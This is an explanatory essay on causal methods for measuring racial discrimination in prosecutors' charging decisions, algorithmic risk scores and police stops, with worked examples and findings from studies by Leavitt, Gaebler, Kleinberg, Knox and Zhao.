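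Leavitt also allows mixed effects, which hold some facts fixed and let others follow each group's usual pattern. An analyst might fix only whether a person would have had a record under equal policing. Among people who would not have had one, a third of the Black arrestees have a record anyway, so prosecutors charge 45% of the Black arrestees in this group, compared with 30% of the white arrestees. Among people who would have had one, the gap is 5 points instead of 15. The average gap depends on the weights as well as on what the analyst fixes. Here it is 11 points if the weights match the Black arrestees and 12 if they match the white arrestees.

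A single randomized experiment can estimate all of these effects. Leavitt proves that the race in a file need not be independent of everything else in it, although researchers usually make it so and many think this is necessary to avoid confounding. An experimenter could mark as Black three quarters of the files that show a record and a quarter of those that don't. The method requires that every prosecutor have the same chance of receiving each kind of file, and that every kind of file used in the estimand appear in the experiment. The experimenter can then average the decisions for each kind of file and apply any chosen weights. The method would fail if prosecutors in heavily policed boroughs received more of the Black-marked files and were also quicker to charge.

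Making race independent of the record affects the answer when researchers take their weights from the design, as they usually do. Leavitt cites a review of experiments that vary several traits at once. Of the articles reviewed, 88% gave every value of a trait the same probability, and fewer than 4% offered a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text.

### The same voters, with and without a preference

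The campaign experiment by Zárate and colleagues, which Leavitt reanalysed, shows how much the weights can matter. Hispanic adults in the United States heard a speech by a hypothetical state representative, introduced as either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken in an American or a native accent. The same voice actor recorded every version. Listeners then rated the candidate on an index from 0 to 1 that combined trust, liking, vote intention and feeling represented.

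Leavitt compared the speeches that included Spanish. He based the weights on the accents of 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic US House candidates who advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating, Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |
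| Common weights | 48% | 52% |

The all-else-equal effect of being Hispanic was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03), because the two candidates received almost the same rating in each accent. The within-race effect was 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). It mostly compares a Hispanic candidate with a native accent, who scored 0.62, to an Anglo candidate with an American accent, who scored 0.49.

Leavitt concludes that these voters do reward Hispanic candidates who campaign in Spanish the way such candidates usually do. But voters who cared only about accents and ignored ethnicity would have produced the same 0.10. Whether to call this a preference for Hispanic candidates depends on whether speaking native Spanish is part of being a Hispanic candidate, and we can't determine that from the ratings.

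The result near zero also has a limited scope. When the speech was entirely in English, listeners did rate the Hispanic candidate higher.

Zárate and colleagues also asked listeners what race they thought the candidate was, and the answers support Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account of perception. Although the introduction stated the candidate's race, 35% of listeners thought the Anglo candidate was Hispanic when he spoke native Spanish, compared with 8% when he spoke English. Similarly, 35% thought the Hispanic candidate was white when he spoke Spanish with an American accent, compared with 6% when he spoke English.

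Leavitt uses these answers to estimate an effect of perceived race, dividing the effect of the name and label on ratings by their effect on perceived race. The estimate for the English speech is 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20). It applies to listeners whose perception of the candidate's race changed because of the name and label, and it assumes that the name and label did not affect anyone else's view of the candidate. If "Josué" also made the candidate seem more foreign to the listeners whose perception changed, the 0.14 may include that effect too. An experimenter who assigns only a name cannot control what else listeners infer from it, and so cannot choose which member of the family to estimate.

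### How much of the objection survives

Leavitt's reply refutes the strongest version of the objection, which is Kohler-Hausmann's conclusion that racial discrimination cannot be defined as a treatment effect of race, because race is not an isolated treatment. The within-race effect is a well-defined causal quantity, and it does not isolate race from its usual associations.

The reply requires that belonging to a racial category be separable, to some extent, from having the traits that go with it. Leavitt argues that actual or presumed descent settles who counts as Black or white, so a file can pair either race with any neighbourhood or record. A white arrestee in Brownsville is unusual but still white. This works well for a file with a few entries but would be harder to apply to whole lives, which is where Holland's problem began.

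Leavitt agrees that the all-else-equal effect leaves out part of race as constructivists understand it, and that researchers often need moral or legal grounds for choosing a different effect. He doesn't say which effect amounts to discrimination. The charging algorithm from the earlier example, which ignores race, has an all-else-equal effect of 0 and a within-race effect of 9 points. Both numbers are correct, and deciding whether the algorithm discriminates requires further argument.

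The remaining disagreement is over Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view that deciding what counts as a confounder is itself a moral choice. Leavitt rightly answers that researchers use "confounding" for two different things. Whether to let records vary with race is a choice about what to measure, and may well be a moral one. But whether harsher prosecutors happened to receive more of the files on Black people is a question of fact, and such an imbalance can distort the estimate whatever anyone thinks about justice.

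### Race as an abstraction

Mossé and colleagues offer a different way to keep race as a cause. They start with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. We can say the bird pecked at an object because it was red, or because it was crimson. Putting both colour and shade in one causal graph would violate modularity, since nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade. They therefore use two models, one for colours and one for shades, with a rule for which shades count as which colour.

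They treat race in the same way. One model contains race, and a more detailed one contains the features that make it up, such as appearance, ancestry, name and social position. Modularity has to hold within each model but not between the two. They think switching to perceived race only postpones the problem, because perceptions of race are as entangled with perceptions of names and schooling as race itself is with names and schooling.

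The simpler model is a valid summary only if it is causally consistent, meaning that all detailed changes that count as the same broad change have the same effect. For example, turning crimson into cyan must affect the bird in the same way as turning scarlet into turquoise. Race may not meet this condition. On a résumé, changing "Greg" to "Jamal" and changing "Harvard" to "Howard" (a historically Black university) could each change the race an employer is likely to infer but have different effects on the chance of an interview.

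The charging office fails the test badly if a prior record is part of race. Moving from a white to a Black arrestee raises the chance of a charge by 5 percentage points if their records are the same. It raises the chance by 35 points if only the Black arrestee has a record, and lowers it by 25 points if only the white arrestee has one. If we draw one arrestee at random from each group, the average difference is 14 points, which is the within-race effect. The abstraction therefore still needs a rule for combining unlike effects. Mossé and colleagues accept that this rule will depend partly on why we think discrimination matters.

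Their framework does help to show what the parties disagree about. They disagree about which features make up a race or a gender, and about which people should receive equal treatment. People can agree on the first question and still disagree on the second. Suppose researchers send a man and a woman to job interviews, both wearing skirts and make-up. Critics may say that clothing is part of gender and should have varied. The researchers can agree that it is part of gender and still hold it fixed, because they want to know how employers treat men who break the usual rules of dress. Similarly, an auditor can believe that heavier policing and the records it produces are part of what it means to be Black in America, and still compare people with equal records because prosecutors owe them equal treatment. Constructivists can accept the 5-point estimate on those terms, as long as nobody calls it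 the whole effect of race.

Researchers also disagree about what should change in the imagined alternative. Mossé and colleagues discuss a child, Oona, whose parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones*. We can ask whether they would let her watch if she were an adult, or if childhood came with different rules. For an arrestee, we can ask whether the prosecutor would have charged a white person, or would have charged this person in a society where being Black did not bring heavier policing and suspicion. Critics of causal methods often have the second kind of question in mind, and Mossé and colleagues argue that it is causal too.

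The second question is much harder to answer because it requires a prediction about a different society, while an experimenter can learn about the first by changing files. Subtracting the 6 points due to heavier policing from the total of 14 predicts a gap of 8, assuming race would still affect other decisions in the same way. Hu's essay in Phenomenal World suggests that it might not once such a large part of racial inequality had gone. If policing became equal, a Black arrestee's record would be evidence of the same things as a white arrestee's, and prosecutors might respond differently to both race and records. The remaining gap could then be larger or smaller than 8 points.

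## Measuring the direct effect of race at one decision

An auditor who only wants to know what prosecutors add to a racial gap can imagine changing the race stated in each file, without predicting how a different society would work. Gaebler and colleagues defined the effect of this change precisely and worked out when an office's ordinary records are enough to estimate it.

### Two deciders

The model has two decision-makers. A police officer perceives a person's race and decides whether to make an arrest. A prosecutor later perceives the race of each arrested person and decides whether to file a charge. The two perceptions will nearly always agree, but they are separate events, so editing the police report could change the prosecutor's perception without changing the officer's.

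Let M equal 1 if the officer makes an arrest and 0 if not, and let Y(b,1) and Y(w,1) be the two potential charging decisions for a person whom the officer arrests. The second-stage effect is the average difference between them among people the police arrested:

SATE_M = E[Y(b,1) − Y(w,1) | M = 1].

In Leavitt's terms this is an all-else-equal effect, weighted by the mix of files that reach the prosecutors.

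The average excludes people whom the police let go. Suppose officers arrest Black people on weaker evidence, and prosecutors drop weak cases equally often regardless of the arrestee's race. SATE_M is then zero, even though the arrests were discriminatory. Gaebler and colleagues say that SATE_M corresponds closely to disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their race.

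One official can sometimes fill both roles. An officer might stop a driver after glimpsing the driver's skin tone, then see a name on the licence that suggests a different race. But it is often hard to imagine an officer's perception of someone's race changing during an encounter, and Gaebler and colleagues accept that this makes the use of force difficult to study with the approach.

### From files to an estimate

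To estimate SATE_M from the office's files, the analyst needs two assumptions. Subset ignorability says that among arrested people who are alike on the recorded factors X, perceived race Z is unrelated to the potential decisions:

Y(z,1) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, for z = b and z = w.

The hidden witness statements in the charging example would violate this. The analyst does not need to know everything that led the police to make the arrests. (Critics dispute whether the assumption is believable when the arrests were themselves biased, which depends partly on where the decision process begins.)

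Overlap is the assumption that every kind of file in the data could belong to either a Black or a white arrestee. If police arrested only Black people for some offence, the analyst would have no white arrestees to compare them with. The analyst could leave that offence out, but the estimate would then apply only to the remaining cases. Analysts can check overlap in the data, but they can't check subset ignorability.

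The derivation takes three steps. We first split the average of Y(b,1) by kind of file, weighting each kind by its share of all arrestees. Subset ignorability then allows us to replace the average for everyone with a given kind of file by the average for the Black arrestees among them, and overlap ensures that there are some. Finally, the prosecutor really did perceive those arrestees as Black, so Y(b,1) is simply the decision Y in the file. Doing the same for Y(w,1) gives

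SATE_M = Σₓ Pr(X = x | M = 1) × (E[Y | Z = b, X = x, M = 1] − E[Y | Z = w, X = x, M = 1]).

Everything on the right is in the files. In the charging example, if half of the arrestees are Black, 55% of all arrestees have no record and 45% have one. The estimate is

0.55 × (35% − 30%) + 0.45 × (65% − 60%) = 5 points.

The estimator in effect gives both groups the same mix of records, which removes the 9 points of the gap that came from unequal records. Prosecutors would then charge 48.5% of Black arrestees and 43.5% of white arrestees.

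Gaebler and colleagues also give a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample:

SE = √ Σₓ (nₓ/n)² × [c_bx(1 − c_bx)/n_bx + c_wx(1 − c_wx)/n_wx].

Here n is the number of files, and nₓ is the number of kind x. Among those files, n_bx is the number of Black arrestees, and c_bx is the share of them whom prosecutors charged. For white arrestees, the same terms are n_wx and c_wx. With 1,000 files, the standard error is 3.2 points, which gives the margin of about 6 points mentioned earlier.

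### What a missing report does

To test the method, Gaebler and colleagues simulated a place where police look for drug deals. Officers arrest Black people more readily than white people who behave the same way, and write more incriminating reports about the Black people they arrest. Prosecutors decide whom to charge using only the stated race, any past drug conviction and the officer's report. The researchers generated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people for each of 25 combinations of police and prosecutor bias.

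When the analyst had all three facts, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 94 to 96% of datasets, no matter how biased the arrests were. When the analyst did not have the officer's report, the intervals contained it in only 1 to 30%.

Leaving out the report made prosecutors look less biased than they were. At the middle level of police bias, the simulation's settings imply that 58% of white arrestees but only 48% of Black arrestees have a report describing a drug deal, because the police arrest more Black people who were not dealing. Such a report raises the chance of a charge by 20 percentage points, so leaving it out lowers the estimated effect by about 2 points (0.10 × 0.20), for example from 20 to 18. The error is fairly small, but with so many cases the intervals extend only about a point either way, so they usually miss the true effect.

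The good result with complete files was expected, because the simulated prosecutors used only information that the analyst also had. It confirms that biased arrests alone do not ruin the estimate. The simulation does not show whether a real office's files are complete enough.

### A real charging office

Gaebler and colleagues then studied felony arrests between 2013 and 2019 in a large US county. The race analysis covered 25,918 cases, 14,686 with a Black arrestee and 11,232 with a non-Hispanic white arrestee. The county seems to have recorded Hispanic arrestees as white, so the researchers used surnames to separate Hispanic from non-Hispanic white arrestees. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black arrestees and 50% of the non-Hispanic white arrestees.

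The data included criminal history, the alleged offences, the place and time of the incident, whether there was a weapon or body-camera footage, and several other factors. Exact matches are scarce with this many factors, since even twenty yes-or-no factors can combine in more than a million ways. The researchers therefore used a linear regression, in which each factor adds a fixed amount to the chance of a charge and the coefficient on race estimates SATE_M.

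Prosecutors were an estimated 0.8 percentage points less likely to charge a Black arrestee than a similar white one, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.8 points less likely to 0.2 points more likely. The same method gave a modest difference by sex. Prosecutors charged 51% of men and 45% of women, and the adjusted difference was 2.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7).

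The regression predicted charges well. Given one case that led to a charge and one that did not, it would rank the charged case higher 86% of the time. But the data left out some information that prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence, so subset ignorability probably does not hold exactly.

To find out how much this could matter, the researchers used a sensitivity analysis developed by Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett. It calculates how far an omitted factor could move the estimate, given how strongly the factor is related to race and to charging after accounting for the recorded factors. It measures the strength of each relationship by the partial R², the share of the remaining variation that the omitted factor would explain. For example, if the recorded factors explain 40% of the variation in charging and adding the omitted one would raise this to 46%, its partial R² with charging is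 10% (0.06 / 0.60).

These numbers are hard to judge on their own, so Gaebler and colleagues used the recorded factors as benchmarks. An omitted factor as strong as the alleged offences or the police district could change the sign of the race estimate, but one as strong as criminal history or the involvement of a weapon could not. In the most extreme case they considered, the omitted factor was as strong as everything in the data except the alleged offences, and including it could bring the estimate above 13 points.

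An error that large would require a factor that is much more common in one group than the other. If a type of evidence raised the chance of a charge by 50 percentage points, it would have to be 28 points more common among white arrestees than among otherwise similar Black arrestees to hide an effect of 13 points. The error would be 0.50 × 0.28 = 0.14, and adding it to the estimate of −0.008 gives about 0.13.

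Gaebler and colleagues conclude that perceived race had a limited effect on charging in this county. That seems reasonable if it means the effect was not large, but the study is much weaker evidence against an effect of 2 or 3 points, which a less extreme omission could hide.

It also doesn't tell us much about other places. Among the studies they review, an analysis of nearly 40,000 people in the federal system found that prosecutors' use of mandatory minimum charges was a main cause of longer sentences for Black defendants. An experiment that varied the suspect's race in hypothetical cases found no bias, and a study of San Francisco found that prosecutors charged white people slightly more often than similar Black people. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) still describes the evidence on charging as mixed.

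### Equal charging rates, unequal burdens

Even a perfect estimate of zero direct effect would not show that charging is fair in a broader sense. Gaebler and colleagues illustrate this with the county's drug cases. Of 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession, 748 (46%) led to a charge, and the charging rates for Black and white arrestees were almost identical. But 464 (62%) of the people charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents.

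Since the charging rates were nearly equal, about 62% of the people arrested must also have been Black. The imbalance arose before the cases reached prosecutors, but their charging decisions preserved it. Gaebler and colleagues argue that if prosecuting these offences does not serve the community's goals, charging people with them creates an unjustified disparate impact (the legal term for a neutral practice that falls more heavily on one group).

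A policy that targets the direct effect has the same limit. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police narrative without names, skin colour or explicit mentions of race. Walia and colleagues built bc2, a tool that uses language models to remove this information, and prosecutors' offices used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In the charging example, such a policy would leave the 9 points that come through the record if prosecutors treated the record as before.

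Hiding race completely is also hard. Walia and colleagues tried to predict the arrestee's race from redacted narratives, and found that they still could when only the information the state requires offices to remove was taken out. bc2 also removes locations and a wider range of physical descriptions, which eliminated 43.1% of the remaining predictive signal. A prosecutor may still be able to infer race from what is left.

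### Algorithms that do not use race

It is easy to hide race from an algorithm, at least in the narrow sense of leaving it out of the inputs. If a score depends only on the prior record, changing the stated race cannot change the score, so SATE_M is zero by construction, without assuming subset ignorability. But the race-blind charging algorithm described earlier still leaves a gap of 9 points.

The gap may be larger if the algorithm is trained on past decisions. Suppose the office trains a model to predict its prosecutors' past charges from the record alone, and half of the arrestees are Black. The model will learn the average charging rates, which are 31.8% for arrestees without a record and 63.3% for those with one. The average scores of Black and white arrestees then differ by 9.5 points. The extra half point comes from the prosecutors' treatment of race. Arrestees with records are more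 likely to be Black, so the difference between the two charging rates includes some of the effect that race had on past charges.

A closer stand-in for race would reproduce more of the 14 points. If the town were completely segregated and the model also used neighbourhood, it could reproduce all of them. A second model that used race instead of neighbourhood would then give each arrestee the same score as the first. But race would have a direct effect of 5 points in the second model and none in the first, so an auditor who checked only the direct effect would pass the first model and fail the second.

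Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that a model without race as an input may still rely on a correlated proxy. They nevertheless think that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved, provided that the law requires organisations to keep the right records.

### What inspecting an algorithm can reveal

They start by distinguishing two algorithms. The screener takes a person's characteristics and returns a score. The trainer uses past data to produce the screener. People choose the outcome the trainer learns to predict, the inputs it may use and the past cases it learns from, and bias can enter through any of these choices.

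A prosecutor may not know, or may not admit, what would have happened if an arrestee had been white, but an auditor can easily test a screener by changing one entry in a file, running the screener again and comparing the results. If race is an input, changing it in every file gives the direct effect of race on the scores exactly. Reading the code is neither necessary nor enough, because the auditor has to run the model to find out what it does.

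Auditors can learn other things from the trainer. If an office says it wants to predict convictions but trains its model on past charges, auditors can see the mismatch in the records. An outside auditor can also train a new model on the same data. If the new model is much more accurate, that would suggest the original designers were careless or tampered with theirs. Auditors can also train a model to predict a different outcome and see how the racial gap changes.

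Kleinberg and colleagues use these choices to divide up a gap in scores. Let f be the quantity the organisation should care about, g the outcome it actually chose, h the best prediction of g from the available inputs, and t the prediction that the trained model makes. If D is the average for Black arrestees minus the average for white arrestees, then

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)].

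The terms are the structural disadvantage that exists before anyone builds the algorithm, followed by the bias from the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure. The equation is always true because everything on the right except D(t) cancels out, but to apply it we have to decide what f is. The table uses two choices of f for the model trained on past charges with the record as its only input, assuming enough data to train it perfectly.

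| | f: charge as if policing had been equal | f: charge by the record as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Structural disadvantage | 3 points | 9 points |
| Choice of outcome | 11 points | 5 points |
| Choice of inputs | −4.5 points | −4.5 points |
| Training procedure | 0 points | 0 points |
| Gap in scores | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |

The inputs reduce the gap here because leaving out race removes most of the prosecutors' direct effect. The 6 points due to heavier policing count as bias from the choice of outcome in one column and as structural disadvantage in the other. Complete access to the algorithm would let an auditor confirm the 9.5 points, but not determine which column is right.

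### When using race narrows the gap

Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that leaving out race can harm the group the omission is meant to protect. Suppose the office could train its model on the outcome in the first column, to predict the charge each person would face if policing had been equal. With the record as its only input, the model predicts 30% for people without a record and 53.3% for people with one, and the racial gap is 7 points. If race is also an input, the model can learn that a record is less predictive when heavier policing may have produced it. It then predicts 50% for Black arrestees with a record and 60% for white arrestees with one, and the gap falls to 3 points.

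SATE_M reverses the ranking of these models. The model without race has a direct effect of zero. The model with race has a direct effect of −10 points among people with a record, or −4.5 points on average, so it appears to discriminate against white arrestees. Anyone who defines disparity as the direct effect must therefore prefer the model with the larger gap.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended four-year US colleges. They simulated admissions with several algorithms and compared them where 14% of the admitted students would have a grade average below 2.75. The admitted class was 7% Black when the algorithm ignored race and 19% Black when it used race. High school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, so the algorithm that ignored race misjudged some Black students who would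 have done well. The sample of Black students was small, and the size of the improvement might differ in other data.

The method also needs an accurate outcome to learn from. In another of their examples, half of all arrests of Black residents are false, and an algorithm uses past arrests to predict who will miss a court date. With race as an input, it can learn to give Black residents' arrests less weight because, by assumption, the court accurately records who failed to appear. If the algorithm instead predicted future arrests by the same police, false arrests would distort the outcome too, and adding race might not help. Even where adding race does help, Kleinberg and colleagues expect courts to be very uncomfortable with it.

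### Access and overrides

All of this requires access to an algorithm's components, including its training data. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make organisations store these components so that people who allege discrimination can examine them. They acknowledge that some systems change too quickly to reconstruct an earlier version unless the company has saved it, and that firms selling algorithms to governments often want to keep the details secret. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

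Inspecting the algorithm is also not enough when an official makes the final decision. Suppose prosecutors receive a score that does not use race, but they more often override a recommendation to release when the arrestee is Black. Race then directly affects the charging decisions, though not the score. Good records would show every override, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, but not what the prosecutor would have done if the arrestee had been white. To estimate that, the auditor must go back to comparing similar files and hope the files include everything relevant that the prosecutor saw.

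## Choosing where the decision process begins

An auditor who compares similar files in the charging office takes the arrests as given, but race may have affected whom the police arrested and therefore who has a file. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that this kind of selection can hide discrimination in later decisions, even if the people the police first noticed were alike in everything but race.

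The main example is police use of force. Police departments keep records of the people officers stop, but usually not of those they see and leave alone. Suppose officers stop white people only for serious offences such as assault, but stop Black people for jaywalking as well. The white people in the records will then have been behaving more dangerously on average, and officers may use force on a larger share of them. An analyst who compares the two groups could conclude that the police are biased against white people.

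Knox and colleagues study encounters rather than individuals. An encounter is any occasion when an officer sees a civilian. To change race, they imagine replacing the civilian with someone of another race who is in the same place at the same time, doing the same thing. The replacement differs in skin tone, dialect, clothing and whatever else the analyst counts as part of race, so the analyst doesn't have to imagine the same person with only their race changed. Anything decided before the officer sees the civilian stays fixed, including how many patrols the department sends to Black neighbourhoods.

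### Four kinds of encounter

Knox and colleagues sort encounters into four groups by what the officer would do with a civilian of each race:

- Always-stop: the officer would stop a civilian of either race, as with an assault in progress.
- Anti-minority stop: the officer would stop a Black civilian but not a white one.
- Anti-white stop: the officer would stop a white civilian but not a Black one.
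- Never-stop: the officer would leave either civilian alone.

The records don't show which group a stop belongs to, because in each case the officer met a civilian of only one race. Stops of Black civilians include both always-stops and anti-minority stops, while stops of white civilians include always-stops and any anti-white stops.

Suppose officers have 100 encounters with Black civilians and 100 comparable encounters with white civilians, and never make anti-white stops.

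| | Always-stop | Stop only if Black | Never-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters in each racial group | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Chance of force in a stop, if white | 50% | 10% | – |
| Chance of force in a stop, if Black | 60% | 20% | – |

(The 10% is what would happen if the officer had to stop the white civilian anyway.)

Officers stop 50 Black civilians and use force on 18 of them (12 + 6), or 36%. They stop 20 white civilians and use force on 10, or 50%. In the stop records, the rate of force is 14 points higher for white civilians, although being Black raises the chance of force by 10 points in every kind of stop. Across all encounters, officers use force on 18% of Black civilians and 10% of white civilians.

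Recording the offence would solve only part of the problem. If the always-stops are all for assault and the anti-minority stops are all for jaywalking, comparing Black and white people stopped for assault gives the correct 10 points. But the records contain no white jaywalkers to compare with the Black ones, so overlap fails for jaywalking.

### Effects that stop records can bound

The same 200 encounters give several different effects of race.

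| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Raw gap among stops | −14 points |
| Direct effect among stops | 10 points |
| Effect among all stops, if race can also change whether a stop occurs | 14 points |
| The same effect among stops of Black civilians | 16 points |
| The same effect among all encounters | 8 points |

The direct effect compares a Black jaywalker's 20% chance of force with the 10% chance a white jaywalker would face if the officer had to make the stop. The last three effects compare the 20% with zero, because the officer would not have stopped the white jaywalker.

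For stops of Black civilians, Knox and colleagues derive a simple correction:

effect among Black stops = Δ + ρF.

Here Δ is the raw gap among stops, F is the share of white stops in which officers use force, and ρ is the share of Black stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. In the example, the disparity is −14 + 0.6 × 50 = 16 points. Had the 50 Black civilians been white, officers would have stopped 40% of them and used force on half of those, or 20% of the original 50. They actually used force on 36%, which is 16 points more.

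The effect among all stops also depends on what would have happened to the 20 white civilians if they had been Black. This can't be determined exactly from the records, because the 36% combines both kinds of stop. But if force is at least as likely in always-stops as in anti-minority stops, the rate for Black civilians in always-stops is between 36% and 90%. It is 36% if force is equally likely in both kinds of stop, and 90% if all 18 uses of force happened in the 20 always-stops. The effect among all stops is then between 7 and 23 points, the narrowest range the data and assumptions allow.

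These bounds rest on four assumptions:

- The records include every use of force, and officers use no force without a stop.
- Officers never make anti-white stops.
- Force is at least as likely in always-stops as in anti-minority stops.
- Encounters with Black and white civilians are comparable once the analyst adjusts for recorded factors.

Knox and colleagues don't claim that the last assumption is true. They argue that other studies of this kind also make it, and that selection would be a problem even if the assumption held.

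The analyst also needs a value for ρ, but the stop records alone are consistent with almost any value. Setting ρ to zero makes the corrected effect equal to the raw gap. So an analyst who treats the raw gap as this effect has assumed, perhaps without realising it, that officers never discriminate in whom they stop.

### The New York stop records

Knox and colleagues applied the method to about 5 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed in a 2019 study of police use of force. They took the value of ρ from earlier research. They calculated that a 2007 analysis by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss implies that differences in prior arrest rates could not explain 32% of stops of Black civilians.

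They checked this against work by Goel, Rao and Shroff on hit rates, the share of stops that produce evidence of the suspected crime. If 6% of white stops and 4% of similar Black stops produce evidence, and always-stops of Black civilians have the same 6% hit rate, then at least a third of Black stops must not be always-stops, even if those other stops never produce evidence. The real hit rates implied a ρ of at least 34%.

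| | Conventional estimate | Corrected estimate, using the 2007 study |
|---|---|---|
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Black civilians | 3.9 | At least 15.5 |
| Extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops, Hispanic civilians | 0.4 | At least 13.0 |
| Share of force against Black and Hispanic civilians that would not have occurred had they been white | 10% | 39% |

The 39% includes all the force used in stops that would not have happened to a white civilian, even if the officer treated everyone alike once a stop began. It therefore does not mean that officers discriminated in 39% of their decisions to use force after a stop.

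The correction also grows in proportion to ρ, so halving ρ would reduce the 39% to about 25%. Knox and colleagues think their value of ρ is probably too low, because past arrests may themselves reflect discrimination. It could also be too high, if officers made some stops for legitimate reasons that the data don't include. The similar result from hit rates is reassuring, but both estimates rely on police records of stops.

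### Comparing risks per encounter

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, avoid ρ by using a causal risk ratio, which is the chance of force in an encounter if the civilian is Black divided by the chance if the civilian is white. If officers use no force without a stop, each chance is the probability of a stop times the probability of force in a stop. We would seem to need the number of encounters that end without a stop, but Bayes' rule makes the total cancel:

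causal risk ratio = (force rate in Black stops / force rate in white stops) × (odds that a stop involves a Black civilian / odds that an encounter does).

The first bracket is the naive risk ratio, and the second is the bias factor. In the example, the naive ratio is 36/50 = 0.72, which suggests that Black civilians face less force. The odds that a stop involves a Black civilian are 50 to 20, and the odds that an encounter does are even, so the bias factor is 2.5. The causal risk ratio is 0.72 × 2.5 = 1.8, which matches 18% divided by 10%.

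This method still requires comparable encounters and complete records of stops, but it allows for anti-white bias in stops and makes no assumption about which stops are more violent. It also requires data on the racial mix of encounters, which the stop records don't contain.

For New York, Zhao and colleagues found a naive ratio of 1.29 between Black and white civilians. When they approximated the mix of encounters with a population survey of the metropolitan area, the ratio rose to 13.6. With samples from a national survey of police contact, it ranged from 16.7 to 32.3. They conclude that the naive analysis may understate the effect of race by a factor of ten or more.

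The direction of that correction is more convincing than its size, because neither survey measures how often police see people. If patrols saw the average Black resident three times as often as the average white resident, the ratio of 13.6 would fall to about 4.5. Heavier patrolling may be unjust, but it happens before the encounter, so this ratio should not include it.

The difficulty remains with local data. Zhao and colleagues also compared stops with the residents of each police precinct, and in several precincts the estimated ratio was above 30. They then assumed that 10% of encounters involve people from the city as a whole, where Black people make up 36.7% of Black and white residents. In a precinct where 2% of residents are Black, this assumption would raise the Black share of encounters to about 5.5% and cut the estimated ratio by almost two thirds. They describe their data as crude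 approximations, though they doubt that missing information could explain the whole effect.

### When the error runs the other way

For most of these effects, the conclusion that stop records understate discrimination depends on the assumption that force is at least as likely in always-stops as in anti-minority stops.

Suppose we swap the rates in the example, so that the chance of force is 10% for white and 20% for Black civilians in always-stops, and 50% and 60% in anti-minority stops. Officers now use force in 44% of Black stops and 10% of white stops, a raw gap of 34 points. This gap overstates the direct effect (still 10 points), the effect among all encounters (20 points) and the effect among all stops (31 points). It still understates the effect among Black stops (40 points).

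This could happen if the officers who most readily stop people because of their race are also the quickest to use force. Knox and colleagues consider their assumption highly plausible and support it by comparing assault with jaywalking. The comparison is persuasive about differences in offences, but the officers may also differ between always-stops and anti-minority stops.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that an effect of race measured only among stops can have the opposite sign from the effects of race on stopping and on force. Suppose officers stop 30% of Black civilians and 50% of white civilians, and use force in 40% and 50% of those stops, so Black civilians fare better at both stages. Suppose also that whether an officer would stop a Black civilian is independent of whether the officer would stop a white one in the same encounter. If the stopped Black civilians had been white, officers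 would have stopped half of them and used force on half of those, or 25%. Officers actually used force on 40%, so being Black raised the risk by 15 points among stopped Black civilians.

The reversal occurs because an analysis of only the Black civilians whom officers stopped omits encounters in which someone avoided a stop because they were Black. Per encounter, the chance of force is 12% for Black civilians and 25% for white civilians. The example includes anti-white stops, which Knox and colleagues rule out, but it shows why an effect among stops can be a poor guide to policing as a whole.

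### Does subset ignorability require a coincidence?

Gaebler and colleagues assume subset ignorability to estimate SATE_M, the direct effect among people already selected. In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) reply that this assumption would require an implausible coincidence.

In the original stop example, if officers treated every stopped person as white, they would use force on 26% of the stopped Black people and 50% of the stopped white people. Subset ignorability requires these two figures to be equal. Knox and colleagues prove that, when encounters are comparable and there are no anti-white stops, the figures are equal only if force is equally likely in always-stops and anti-minority stops. If there are anti-white stops, the average rate of force across always-stops and anti-minority stops must exactly match the average across always-stops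 and anti-white stops. If encounters also differ in unrecorded ways from the start, the resulting bias must exactly cancel the bias from selection. Even an experiment that randomly assigned civilians to encounters could not guarantee that the two figures would be equal.

Gaebler and colleagues answer by pointing to the order of events. A prosecutor perceives an arrestee's race after the arrest, so that perception cannot have caused the arrest. An officer's private suspicion may have led to the arrest, but the prosecutor learns of it only through the file. If the analyst has everything in the file that the prosecutor used, two people with identical files whom the prosecutor perceives as the same race have the same chance of being charged, even if one of them would have avoided arrest had they been white. The balance therefore follows from how prosecutors make decisions and doesn't require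 a coincidence.

The critics' own analysis allows for this. Knox and colleagues show that subset ignorability holds among otherwise comparable encounters if no unrecorded factor affects both selection and the later decision. They reject that condition for the use of force because the same officer usually makes both decisions, and that officer's mood or suspicion can influence both. They were also responding to an earlier version of the Gaebler paper, which said its formal results held whether one person or two made the decisions. The published version still presents a general theorem but concedes that the use of force is a hard case.

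So each side is right about its main case. Discriminatory arrests don't by themselves invalidate a study of charging if the analyst has nearly all the information the prosecutor used. The same can't be said of discriminatory stops and a study of police use of force based on stop records, unless those records also show what made the officer suspicious, which they rarely do.

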